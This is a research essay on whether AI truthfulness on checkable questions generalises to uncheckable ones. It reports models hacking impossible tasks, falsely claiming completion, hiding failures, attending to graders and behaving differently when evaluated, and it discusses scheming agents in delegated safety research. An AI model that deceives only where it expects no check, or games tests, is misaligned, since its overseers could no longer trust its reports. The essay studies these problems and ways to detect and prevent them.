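Developers publish their own test results in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's results suggest that its newer models report their work more honestly than the ones Greenblatt used. In one test, a model summarises a prewritten record of a coding session that contains failures a user would probably miss, such as unsuccessful tests or missing features. Claude Mythos Preview failed to disclose them 27.6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 only 3.7%. Anthropic also checked models' reports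 for false numbers. Opus 4.8 never gave any, whereas Opus 4.5 had been especially prone to this, which fits Greenblatt's experience.

The coding test is useful because it measures honesty about failures that the test's designers know about but an ordinary user probably would not. Still, the failures are clear-cut, and the model summarises a prepared record instead of a long project it has struggled with. So a low rate of dishonesty on this test doesn't show how a model would report a doubtful research result.

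Other published measures cover less of the problem. The honesty chapter in one of Anthropic's system cards deals with factual questions and false premises, which testers can check against known answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties, but this is a general judgement and doesn't measure how often summaries are misleading.

*Section 4a*, a summary of the alignment assessment for Mythos Preview, reports large reductions in important omissions and in misleading claims about the model's own actions. It also reports occasional cases in which the model internally considered how a grader would score its work but didn't mention this in its written reasoning. A model can evidently become more honest on average and still pay attention to how it is evaluated.

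Working only from public documents, Greenblatt guessed that Mythos Preview was somewhat better than its predecessors but not hugely so. He noted that it still hacked about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, about the same rate as earlier models. He also argued that companies naturally improve whatever they measure. He sees the worst behaviour on tasks near the limit of what a model can do, so he thinks a fixed test becomes less informative as models improve.

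He allows for this in his forecasts by assuming that the tasks get harder as the models get better. In April 2026, he gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually gone. He expects the easily noticed forms to decline fastest, because they annoy paying customers and slow the companies' own research.

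He thinks similar behaviour is very likely to persist where experts often disagree, programs can't help, and checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing it. Much of the safety research that people may want to delegate to AI is work of this kind. A low failure rate on a fixed set of coding records can't show whether either forecast is right, because the records don't get harder as the models improve, and testers can easily identify the failures in them.

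## What truthfulness on checkable questions shows about the rest

Suppose a developer tests a model on thousands of checkable questions and finds no false answers. How much the developer should trust the model's other answers depends on which policies the developer considered possible before the test, and on how a model following each policy would have answered the test questions.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the developer starts with a 50% probability that the model has an honest policy, 30% that it has a conditional one and 20% that it misleads everywhere. Suppose also that the model knows the answers to all the test questions, so an honest model would get every one right, and that a model that misleads everywhere would answer half of them falsely. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, multiplies each starting probability by the chance that the policy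 would produce the observed record, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Ten clean answers divide the 20% by 1,024, which leaves about 0.02%. The other two probabilities don't shrink at all, because both policies predict a clean record with certainty. Rescaling gives

honest policy: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 62.5%

conditional policy: 0.3 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 37.5%.

Ten thousand more questions of the same kind would not change these figures. The rise from 50% to 62.5% came only from ruling out the model that misleads everywhere. Given the same record, a colleague who began with 10% for the honest policy and 70% for the conditional one would end up at 12.5% and 87.5%. The two would disagree about the model's uncheckable answers as much as before.

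### Answers that would separate the two policies

A conditional model has to judge which questions are checkable, and its mistakes can expose it. Suppose it mistakes one checkable question in 20 for an uncheckable one and answers half of those falsely. The developer would catch it on 2.5% of checkable questions, and 100 truthful answers to such questions would raise the probability that a model is honest from 62.5% to about 95%.

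As the calculation for the 100 questions showed, though, a cautious model can benefit from limiting its falsehoods to questions where it is highly confident that nobody can check. If the developer would catch such a model on one question in a thousand, 100 answers with no detected falsehood raise the probability that the model is honest to only 65%, and it takes about 2,400 to reach 95%. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of honesty when a model is good at recognising what people can check, and more capable models are probably better at this.

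The developer can learn faster by auditing questions that look uncheckable. Honest models make mistakes on these too, so suppose that an honest model would get 10% of them wrong and a conditional one 40%. Each right answer then multiplies the odds of honesty by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25. The table starts from the 62.5% probability of honesty after the clean record.

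| Wrong answers in ten audits | Probability that the model is honest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 1 | 94% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 3 | 31% |
| 4 | 7% |

A developer can thus learn more from ten audits than from ten thousand ordinary test questions, but how much depends heavily on the assumed rate of honest mistakes. If an honest model would get 30% of these questions wrong, ten clean audits would raise the developer's confidence only to 89%.

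Audits provide evidence about unaudited answers only if the model can't tell which questions the developer will audit. If it can, the audited questions are just more questions where the model can expect to be checked. Audits are also limited to questions that some check, however difficult, can settle. A model might be truthful about all of those and persuasive about the rest, and audits would then provide as little evidence about the rest as the original test did. Any evidence applies only to the model that was tested, since further training can reverse early honesty.

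### A theorem about finite tests

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) turns the point about repeated questions into a theorem. The theorem assumes that the evaluator observes the model in a finite set of situations, that the model's policy may depend on cues correlated with being tested, and that at least two possible policies behave identically in every tested situation but differently in some others. Under these assumptions, no test based on behaviour in those situations can determine which of the two policies the model has, because testing only narrows the possibilities to policies that would have passed.

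The theorem depends mostly on the third assumption. If two policies behave identically in the test, then almost by definition the test can't tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional limit, not a universal impossibility result, and accepts that behavioural tests are good at finding faults.

A simulation illustrates the theorem. An agent crosses a grid with patches of deadly lava, and in the tests guard rails always mark the safe bridge. One policy avoids the lava whether or not there are rails. Another follows the safe path when it sees plenty of rails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Across 100,000 test runs, the first policy failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When the rails appeared in only half the layouts, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%.

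Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to respond differently when the prompt announced an evaluation. The model switched correctly on every new question when the announcement used the wording from training, but the switching largely broke down with reworded announcements. This suggests that varying the wording of a test could expose a crude switch, though a model that had learned a subtler cue might pass.

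A second result limits how far behaviour can differ between testing and ordinary use:

V ≤ √(2 × I).

V is the largest difference in the probability of any kind of response between the two settings. I is the mutual information between the cues and the setting, which measures how much the cues reveal about which setting the model is in. If I is 0, the model behaves the same way in both settings. If I is 0.01 (in natural units), no kind of response can be more than 14 percentage points more common in one setting than in the other. Once I reaches 0.5, the limit on V is 1, which rules out no difference in behavior.

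This supports choosing which answers to audit at random, after the model has given them. The model then has no cue about which answers will be audited, so the audited ones are a fair sample of the answers in that pool. Random audits can't extend this result to uncheckable questions, because the model can use a question's subject to guess whether its answer can be checked.

### What is possible and what is likely

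The specially trained model shows that a language model can pass an evaluation and behave differently elsewhere. It isn't evidence of how often ordinary training produces such a model, because its builder set out to make one. A calculator could get any finite list of sums right and the next one wrong. People trust calculators anyway because they know how manufacturers make them and that the process doesn't tend to produce such devices.

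Nobody has comparable knowledge of how training shapes a language model, so the 30% for the conditional policy in the illustration is a guess. Neither the theorem about finite tests nor Friedl and colleagues' Theorem 5.2 can replace it with a measurement. That requires experiments on what models do outside the range of questions they were trained on.

### Learning from easy questions

The most encouraging experiments concern *easy-to-hard generalization*, or how a model trained on items the evaluator can judge behaves on items the evaluator cannot. Researchers usually approximate this by training on easy questions and testing on hard ones whose answers they know.

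Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave open language models either easy or hard examples to learn from and then tested them on hard questions. The questions ranged from third-grade science to college physics, and the training was light, with about ten solved examples in the prompt or 160 examples for adjusting the model. The researchers calculated

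share of the gap recovered = (E − U) / (H − U),

where E, H and U are the model's accuracy on hard questions after easy examples, after hard examples and without any examples. A share of 100% means that easy examples helped as much as hard ones. Across four sets of questions and several definitions of difficulty, the share was usually between 70% and 100%.

Easier examples recovered a smaller share of the accuracy gain from hard examples when the jump in difficulty was larger. On college science questions, the share was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples. The full gain may also be small. If hard examples would raise accuracy from 50% to 54%, recovering 75% of that gain would add three points.

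Hase and colleagues found that training on easy examples could work better than training on hard ones when people mislabel the hard ones more often. On one science test, a model trained on easy examples with 10% wrong labels did better than one trained on hard examples with 20% wrong labels. A developer who leaves out questions that raters can't judge may therefore lose little accuracy.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model to judge the steps of solutions to easier competition mathematics problems (levels 1 to 3 of 5), then used it to score attempts at problems of every level. They reasoned that judging a solution is easier than producing one, so an evaluator's skill might extend to harder problems than a solver's would. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 34.0% of a 500-problem test, compared with 33.0% for the best earlier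 model of its kind, which had learned from problems at all levels.

Most of the improvement came on the easier problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On the harder problems, levels 4 and 5, it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, which is about three more problems out of roughly 260. The evaluator helped more clearly when it chose among many attempted solutions than when it served as a reward in training. When it chose among solutions, its advantage over a majority vote was larger on the hard problems.

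### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Those experiments used reliable labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked what happens when the supervisor makes mistakes. At OpenAI, they trained a small model, let it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, errors included. They measured the result as

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

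where the ceiling is the large model's performance when it learns from correct labels. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would score 0.

On language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap. With an extra training term that encouraged confident predictions, it recovered nearly 80%. The results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Reward models do this task in RLHF, so the weakest results came in the case closest to how real assistants are trained.

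*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a theoretical paper from 2025, helps explain when a strong model can outperform the weaker model that supervises it. It traces the main limits to the weak model's errors and the training objective, and recommends against training the strong model for too long, because it will start to fit its supervisor's mistakes. A strong model that looks independent of its evaluator early in training may therefore look less so later.

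### Later tests of the same hope

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a less hopeful conclusion. They estimated how hard each question is from the recorded results of more than 4,000 language models. In their formula, the chance that a model of ability θ solves a question of difficulty β is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

so a model solves a question half the time when its ability equals the difficulty. They sorted six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, trained seven small and medium-sized models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others.

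Training helped most on questions at neighbouring levels of difficulty and less as the gap widened. When the gap was large, the models sometimes did worse than before training. On one broad test of knowledge, a model trained on the easiest tenth of the questions improved on other easy ones but did worse on the harder half. Kordi and colleagues conclude that the 2024 studies may have overestimated how much training on easy questions helps with harder ones.

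The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies define difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues relied mostly on what people find hard, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. Kordi and colleagues measured what models find hard and found that in most cases it was only weakly related to what people find hard. Difficulty for people matters more to a developer who worries about what raters can check. A question can be too hard for the rater but routine for the model, in which case what the model learns from easier questions doesn't have to generalize far.

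The training method may also matter. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small planning-type problems and tested them on larger ones. Every method tested except plain supervised fine-tuning improved results on the hard problems. Models had more trouble applying a procedure to problems written in a different way than to bigger problems. This is a reason for caution here, because uncheckable questions often differ from checkable ones in form as well as difficulty.

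### Why accuracy is not yet honesty

All these experiments measure accuracy, and on most of their questions the true answer is also the one an evaluator would approve. In the study by Hase and colleagues, an evaluator simulator would have scored as well as an honest model. The examples all had correct labels, so it would have learned to predict what a well-informed marker would say. On a college physics question, it would have predicted that marker's answer, which is the right one.

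The results show that skill learned on easy questions can carry over to hard ones. This makes it less likely that an honest model would fail on uncheckable questions because nobody corrected it there. But it barely changes the 62.5% and 37.5%, because neither policy implies that the model lacks the skill.

Hase and colleagues suggest that a few easy examples may lead a model to answer from an internal representation of what is true, which would work the same way at every level of difficulty. If so, that would be a reason to expect honesty. But a model could get the same scores by answering from a representation of what a textbook would say, and it would then give wrong answers wherever the textbooks are wrong.

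The experiments by Burns and colleagues are more informative, because their supervisor made mistakes and the student often didn't repeat them. Burns and colleagues warn that copying the supervisor's mistakes may have been unusually difficult in their set-up. A large language model can predict human errors well, but little in its training would have taught it the errors of a particular small model. In Friedl and colleagues' terms, many of the supervisor's mistakes may not have been learnable. Burns and colleagues also note that their models had already been trained on text by people who knew the right answers, which may have made the knowledge artificially easy to draw out.

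A more informative experiment would use a supervisor whose mistakes the model can predict. Burns and colleagues mention third-graders as a possible source of labels. Researchers could train a model on third-graders' answers to questions that children get right, then test it on questions where children share a well-known misconception, such as whether a heavy ball falls faster than a light one. A model that simulates its evaluator would give the children's answer, while an honest model would give the correct one. Accuracy on those questions would be evidence about honesty, provided that nothing in the prompt suggested that someone else was now grading the answers.

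### Reading the answer from inside the model

If a model represents the true answer to an uncheckable question but gives a different one, its internal activity might reveal the difference. A probe that reliably detected the true answer from that activity would make the model's answers easy to audit. Even an imperfect probe would help if it made errors on different questions than the model and the raters do.

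Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), using models they had trained to be wrong in a known way. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a false rule when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for instance, a sum counts as correct under Bob's rule only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers trained eight open models on each of 12 such tasks, producing 96 models.

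Mallen and colleagues then trained probes on the models' activity while the models answered Alice's easiest questions, and tested the probes on Bob's hardest ones. This imitates a developer who can train a probe only on questions whose answers people can check, but needs it for harder questions that the model answers falsely. Probes that had learned Bob's false answers had an average AUROC of 0.53, and probes that had learned the truth from Alice's questions averaged 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, which they report as recovering 75% of the gap between those averages. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

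Probes in the middle layers of the networks usually tracked the truth whichever name was in the prompt, but probes in later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to output. Because Alice's answers are true, both kinds of probe fit the training data equally well, which is a version of the problem with the two reporters for the vault. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer that worked well on the training questions. The share of the gap that the best method recovered varied by task, from 40% on science exam questions to 92% on a geography task, excluding two tasks where the gap was too small to measure well.

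They also built an alarm that needed no examples of false answers. It learned what the network's activity normally looks like on Alice's easy questions and flagged anything unusual. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of about 0.95. But Bob's name is the switch and appears in every one of his prompts, so the alarm may have been partly detecting the name. A model that had gradually become persuasive without a switch might not set off the alarm.

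These results are good evidence that a model can keep a readable record of the truth while it says something false. But they may not carry over to a model that learned from raters to be persuasive. Half of the training required correct answers, so the models had to keep the knowledge available. Training on approval doesn't require correct answers to uncheckable questions, so a model might stop working out the truth about them. The false rules were also simple and had nothing to do with what would convince anyone.

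The most serious difference is that an evaluator's beliefs are harder to rule out than Bob's answers. Bob's rule often gives the wrong answer to Alice's easy questions, so a probe that read Bob's answer would have failed in training. An evaluator's beliefs match the truth on every checkable question, so a probe trained on those questions might learn to read what the evaluator would believe. It would then agree with the model's persuasive answers, and the developer would take that agreement as evidence that the model is honest.

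Evidence from models trained with reward is mixed. Wen and colleagues' probe failed, but Bottman and Oblomkov's classifier succeeded. Before relying on a probe, a developer could test it on audited questions that the evaluator got wrong, since only those show whether the probe detects the truth or the evaluator's opinion.

### Handing over safety research

The gap between a good record on checkable questions and trustworthiness on other questions matters most when people delegate work they can't check. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, examine a plan that some researchers favour for making very capable AI safe. Each generation of AI agents would do much of the safety research on the next, and people would hand over more of the work as the agents improved. Each step would end with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't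 scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals).

The argument applies even if the agents sabotage nothing. Suppose an agent has a spotless record on writing code and running experiments, which people can check. It then has to say what the experiments imply about its successor, a fuzzy task that people judge badly. Its record doesn't show whether it will give its best guess or the conclusion that its reviewers find most convincing. Even an honest agent may be wrong in ways that reviewers miss.

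Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to be harder to find than those in human research. Agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to the model being tested what the test is about. They can also produce more work than people have time to review, and some of their arguments may be too difficult for human reviewers to assess. In many fields, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but here the first sign of a mistake could be a dangerous system already in use.

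Correct studies can still add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each find the next agent safe but share a hidden assumption. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance the agent is scheming, and that each study gives a reassuring result 90% of the time if it isn't and 30% of the time if it is. If the studies are independent, ten reassuring results cut the chance of scheming to about 1 in 240,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case each study would give a reassuring result 90% of the time even if the agent were scheming. Ten reassuring results then cut the chance of scheming only to about 1 in 41, or 2.4%. Another hundred reassuring studies with the same assumption would leave it there, just as more checkable questions left the developer at 62.5%.

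The paper gives reasons to expect these failures but doesn't estimate how often they would happen. Human researchers also share assumptions and overlook errors. The paper cites figures showing that recent models misreport difficult work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. People could detect the cheating and false claims because they knew the tasks were impossible.

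Others are more hopeful that good behaviour will spread from checkable work. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2026 interview in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of mostly verifiable tasks will carry over to tasks that nobody can verify. Models already write well, for example, although no program can score good writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people are reliable judges of writing, so models probably learned to write well from direct feedback. Hase and colleagues concluded from their experiments that supervising models on hard tasks may be easier than researchers had thought. But they warned that their results may not extend to questions for which almost no amount of human effort produces reliable labels, such as unsolved scientific problems. Much of the research in the delegation plan involves questions like these.

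To rely on truthfulness carrying over from checkable questions to uncheckable ones, people would have to predict it from a good theory of generalization or measure it on the hard tasks. No adequate theory exists yet, and measurement requires knowing the right answers. Bowkis and colleagues propose two partial substitutes. The first is to have a non-expert supervise tasks that only an expert can judge, while withholding the expert's verdict. The second is to give agents the records of real research projects that people completed after the agents' training data ends, and compare the agents' conclusions with what the researchers eventually found. Such a project looks like an open question to the agent, so it can serve as a hidden audit. These audits can only cover questions that people have managed to answer.

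## Changing the training so that truthfulness does not depend on checking

A developer can change what training rewards even without knowing how honest the model is on uncheckable questions. In the made-up example with 100 questions, the conditional policy gained its advantage on the 30 that the rater couldn't check, so the most direct change is to stop scoring those answers.

### Scoring only the clear cases

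In 2021, Christiano proposed training models only on answers whose labels people have strong reason to trust. He wanted two labelling processes. In the simple one, a person might watch a video and answer a question about it. The complex one would use more evidence and help from AI, so it could catch the simple one's mistakes. The developer would leave a question out unless the right answer was clear.

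The model then gets no extra reward for persuasion, but the honest and conditional policies still score equally on the remaining questions. Christiano used the two labelling processes to help tell the policies apart. The developer trains the model on questions that the simple process answers correctly, then tests it on harder ones that only the complex process gets right. If the model repeats the simple process's mistakes, the developer discards it and trains again from scratch.

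In the supply contract example, the English-only rater would be the simple process and a professional translator would be the complex one. The developer would train the assistant on English contracts and test it on Polish clauses that would surprise the rater. An assistant that simulates the rater would say prices are fixed until December, and fail. An assistant that simulates the translator would pass, and so would an honest assistant. These two differ only on clauses that the translator would misread, so the developer would need a better check, perhaps a Polish contract lawyer, to tell them apart.

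Starting again from scratch is expensive, and Christiano also sketched a way to make the honest policy easier to learn. In his example, a model needs a trillion bits of information to describe the world. It needs another 1,000 to predict what a person would answer, or another 10,000 to put its own picture of the world into words. A training method biased towards simpler models would therefore favour predicting people. Christiano suggested giving one model both kinds of output and requiring them to agree on trusted questions. Knowing how to use language correctly reveals a lot about how people talk, so this requirement might save about 10,000 of the 11,000 bits that the two outputs need. A model with both outputs would then need no more bits than one that only predicts people. This would remove the honest policy's disadvantage but would not make training favour it, and Christiano thought it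 unlikely that the details would hold up.

Filtering also has to be very thorough. Suppose the developer overlooks three of the 30 uncheckable questions and removes the rest. With the approval rates used earlier, the conditional policy still scores about 0.01 higher than the honest one on the remaining 73 questions. A model would gain from the conditional policy only if it misjudged fewer than about 2.3% of those questions, compared with 19% before filtering. Christiano warned that even a small advantage can decide the outcome if the dataset is large enough.

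He therefore aimed for labels with no errors that the model can identify. If a person counts the chairs in a room and misses one hidden from the camera, the wrong label does little harm as long as the model has no sign of the hidden chair either. In Friedl and colleagues' terms, such a mistake isn't learnable.

### Auditing at random

If the developer does score uncheckable answers, occasional audits can change which ones earn more. Suppose the developer audits a share a of the answers to the 30 questions. An audited true answer earns 1 and an audited falsehood costs c. The rater scores the rest as before, approving 60% of true answers and 85% of persuasive falsehoods. The average rewards are

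true answer: (1 − a) × 0.60 + a

persuasive falsehood: (1 − a) × 0.85 − a × c.

The true answer earns more when

a > 0.25 / (1.25 + c).

If the model loses the reward for a detected falsehood but gets no further penalty (c = 0), the developer has to audit more than 20% of these answers. A penalty of 1 lowers the required share to about 11%, which is three or four audits per 100 questions overall, and a penalty of 4 lowers it to about 5%. If auditors reach the wrong verdict at random one time in ten, the share required with a penalty of 1 rises to about 14%.

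A heavy penalty reduces the number of audits needed, but it also punishes honest mistakes. If a correct answer scores 1, an audited honest guess with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.4 on average when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, and −0.5 when the penalty is 4. Heavy penalties therefore push an honest model to decline questions where its guess would have been useful.

Like the announced audit described earlier, random audits can make a model truthful even if it is an evaluator simulator or is honest only as a means to another goal. Because the verdicts feed into training, random audits also correct honest mistakes that the ordinary rater would have missed. The incentive to be truthful disappears wherever the model can predict that the developer won't audit. If auditors can settle only 15 of the 30 questions and the model can tell which, a persuasive falsehood still earns 0.25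 more on each of the other 15, however large the penalty.

### What the training record leaves out

Audits give developers information they can't get from the training record. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses training in which a program checks answers, accepting every right one and some wrong ones. A complete log of prompts, answers, verdicts and changes to the model would look the same whether all the accepted answers were right or some were wrong, because correctness affects the log only through the program's verdicts.

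Therefore, no method that uses only this log can reliably detect or identify the accepted errors. Such a method also cannot guarantee to reduce them without losing some right answers. This limit also applies to penalising the model for drifting from its starting policy. These are worst-case results. A developer who knows something about the likely errors from another source can do better, but only because that knowledge adds information about correctness.

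In a simulation, the effect of training depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. When that share was 10%, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Accepted wrong answers contribute to each training step in proportion to their share, so a larger share pushes the model more strongly towards producing more of them.

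Moya and colleagues use audits to counter this push. At each training step, they work out which change to the model would make the audited errors less likely, then remove any part of that change that would alter the overall acceptance rate. Every accepted answer is either right or wrong, so the remaining change replaces accepted errors with accepted right answers. This guarantee assumes that the audits are accurate and cover every kind of accepted error the model produces, and that training follows the mathematics exactly.

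The researchers tested the method on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checking program looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits but a wrong beginning, so a model could pass by copying it. After ordinary training, the program accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% of its answers were correct. Correctness reached 97.2% when the researchers audited every accepted answer and applied the correction, and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter.

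The small loss from auditing only a quarter is probably due largely to the task. Copying the hint worked on every prompt, so each detected case was evidence against copying it on any prompt. Zhang's programs passed weak tests for reasons particular to each task, so an audit of them would provide much less to generalise from. The auditors could also settle every question in the experiment, so the results don't show how the model would have behaved on questions that no audit could settle.

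### Rating advice after its consequences

Some answers become checkable once people act on them. A shopper can't check an assistant's claim about a television before buying it but will find out at home whether it is true. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) moved the rating to that later point. A simulated customer talked to the assistant and chose a product, a language model simulated the outcome, and the customer only then compared the assistant's service with an alternative.

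The delay matters because an assistant can influence what a customer expects but can't change what the product does. If it falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, the customer's expectations rise, but the television in the simulation stays the same. Liang and colleagues argue that this helps even if the simulation contains errors, because those errors don't depend on what the assistant told the customer. But Friedl and colleagues' theorem suggests that if the simulator is consistently wrong about something, the assistant could learn to match its mistake.

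For a test with 200 people, the researchers trained one version of Llama-3-8B on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after the outcome. Participants asked an assistant about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
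|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People who had just finished the conversation rated the two assistants almost equally. A developer who compared only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more truthful assistant.

The training covered only shopping, but some of the improvement carried over to other subjects. On tests for hallucination (invented facts), the average score improved from 0.44 for the original model to 0.50 after training with outcomes, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate ratings. Sycophancy changed much less, from 0.685 to 0.667, where lower is better. These tests have known answers, so they are weak evidence about claims that nobody can check.

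Delaying the rating does not discourage misleading persuasion when the outcome never appears or appears only after the rating. In the study with people, participants who bought nothing got no further information. If training works the same way, an assistant could discourage a good purchase with a false warning without losing reward. The booking chatbot did something similar when it talked users out of travelling. A developer could look for the problem by comparing the accuracy of claims customers can test before rating, such as a television's resolution, with that of claims they can test only afterwards, such as how long it lasts.

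The outcomes in Liang and colleagues' study were also easy to simulate, because the researchers had written each product's features themselves. If the claim is that a result from a small AI model will hold for a much larger one, simulating the outcome requires the same knowledge that the rater lacks, so the developer would have to wait for the real experiment.

### Rewarding admissions separately

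Greenblatt found that Claude models often admitted to unfinished work as soon as he asked. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to make that question part of training. After its main answer, the model writes a *confession*, in which it lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps the reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

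OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved half the time, it would have failed to confess to about 9% of its misbehaviour.

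Confessions are attractive for uncheckable work because the scorer doesn't need to know the truth. But a model that can fool the scorer of its main answer might fool the scorer of its confession too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty will usually be the easier way to earn the reward for the confession. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so cheating earns more reward for the main answer. In the confession, a false denial might also succeed 50% of the time. But the model can show exactly how it tricked the tests, and if that convinces the scorer more than 50% of the time, admitting it earns more.

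One experiment supports this argument. OpenAI asked the model for text whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. A weak scorer that was bad at counting graded both the text and the model's confession. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the scorer increasingly accepted these sentences. Yet the confessions became more accurate during the same training, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

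A miscounted sentence is easy to verify once someone points it out, but many claims remain hard to verify even then. The assistant with the Polish contract could confess by quoting the price clause and translating it, but a scorer that doesn't read Polish couldn't check the translation any better than the original answer. If the scorer preferred a confident claim of having followed instructions, training on confessions would also reward persuasion. OpenAI's tests covered behaviour that its researchers could identify, so the tests don't show how often this would happen.

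Confessions can't reveal an honest mistake that the model hasn't noticed, and OpenAI reports that nearly all the missed cases involved genuine confusion. Confessions may also leave out motives. One test in later training included a statement that the developers would not deploy the model if it scored above 50%. According to Barak and colleagues, many of the model's confessions admitted to wrong answers without explicitly saying why it gave them, and the model did worse on this test than before training. They add that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about but not to problems people didn't think to ask about.

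The model's main answers can remain as persuasive as before, because the reward for confessions doesn't change how those answers are rewarded. To find out whether the confessions are honest where they are hardest to check, a developer would have to audit some of them. The audit should include confessions about good work, since a model that has learned to admit faults may also admit to faults it didn't commit.

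### Training honesty on unrelated examples

A developer can also reward honesty on examples that people can judge and hope it carries over to examples they cannot judge. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tested this at Anthropic with Claude models that gave false answers in five settings. They used no labelled examples from those settings, just as a developer has none for uncheckable questions.

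In one setting, the model received extra instructions in a code that shifted each letter by 19 places. It followed them but denied knowing of any extra instructions. A person who can't read the code can't tell that the denial is false, although the model's compliance shows that it understood the instructions.

The training examples covered different topics from the five test settings. In one, the model played a car technician instructed to play down safety faults, and a user asked whether it had any deceptive instructions. The researchers trained the model to answer truthfully. This raised the average rate of honest answers across the five settings from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. Training on unrelated code or general text did much less, so the gain didn't come only from disrupting the models' earlier training.

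The results varied between settings. Honesty reached about 80% or more in three of them, including the one with coded instructions. It improved least in a setting where researchers had trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. That model answered honestly 36% of the time after honesty training and 10% of the time with prompting alone. This result is discouraging because the setting most resembles a model that has learned to seek approval. But the test also used a smaller Claude model and questions about the model's own goals, which it may not have been able to describe well.

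Wang and colleagues also had the models judge, in a separate conversation, whether their own earlier statements were false. The models did this fairly well without extra training, with an average AUROC of 0.82, and the best honesty method raised it to 0.88. So models trained to give a false answer often didn't defend it in the separate conversation. A developer might use such judgements as part of the reward. The model could then learn to make false statements that it no longer flags, though the study didn't test this.

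Honesty training of this kind could work on a patchwork of habits or a gated policy if it strengthens honest reporting in general. But it could also teach the assistant only to admit deception when asked about it. The assistant would then admit to the Polish clause when questioned but still leave it out of its first answer.

### Giving the evaluator an opponent to listen to

A developer can help the evaluator check more, rather than change when or how often people check. The best recent evidence comes from *debate*, in which one AI gives an answer and another argues against it before a judge decides. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics. The judge was a smaller, weaker Gemini model that never saw the correct answers. The model being trained learned to play both solver and critic.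 The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that it won, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, because it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge's verdicts kept tracking correctness for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed close to its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Staying near the peak matters more than raising it by two points, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

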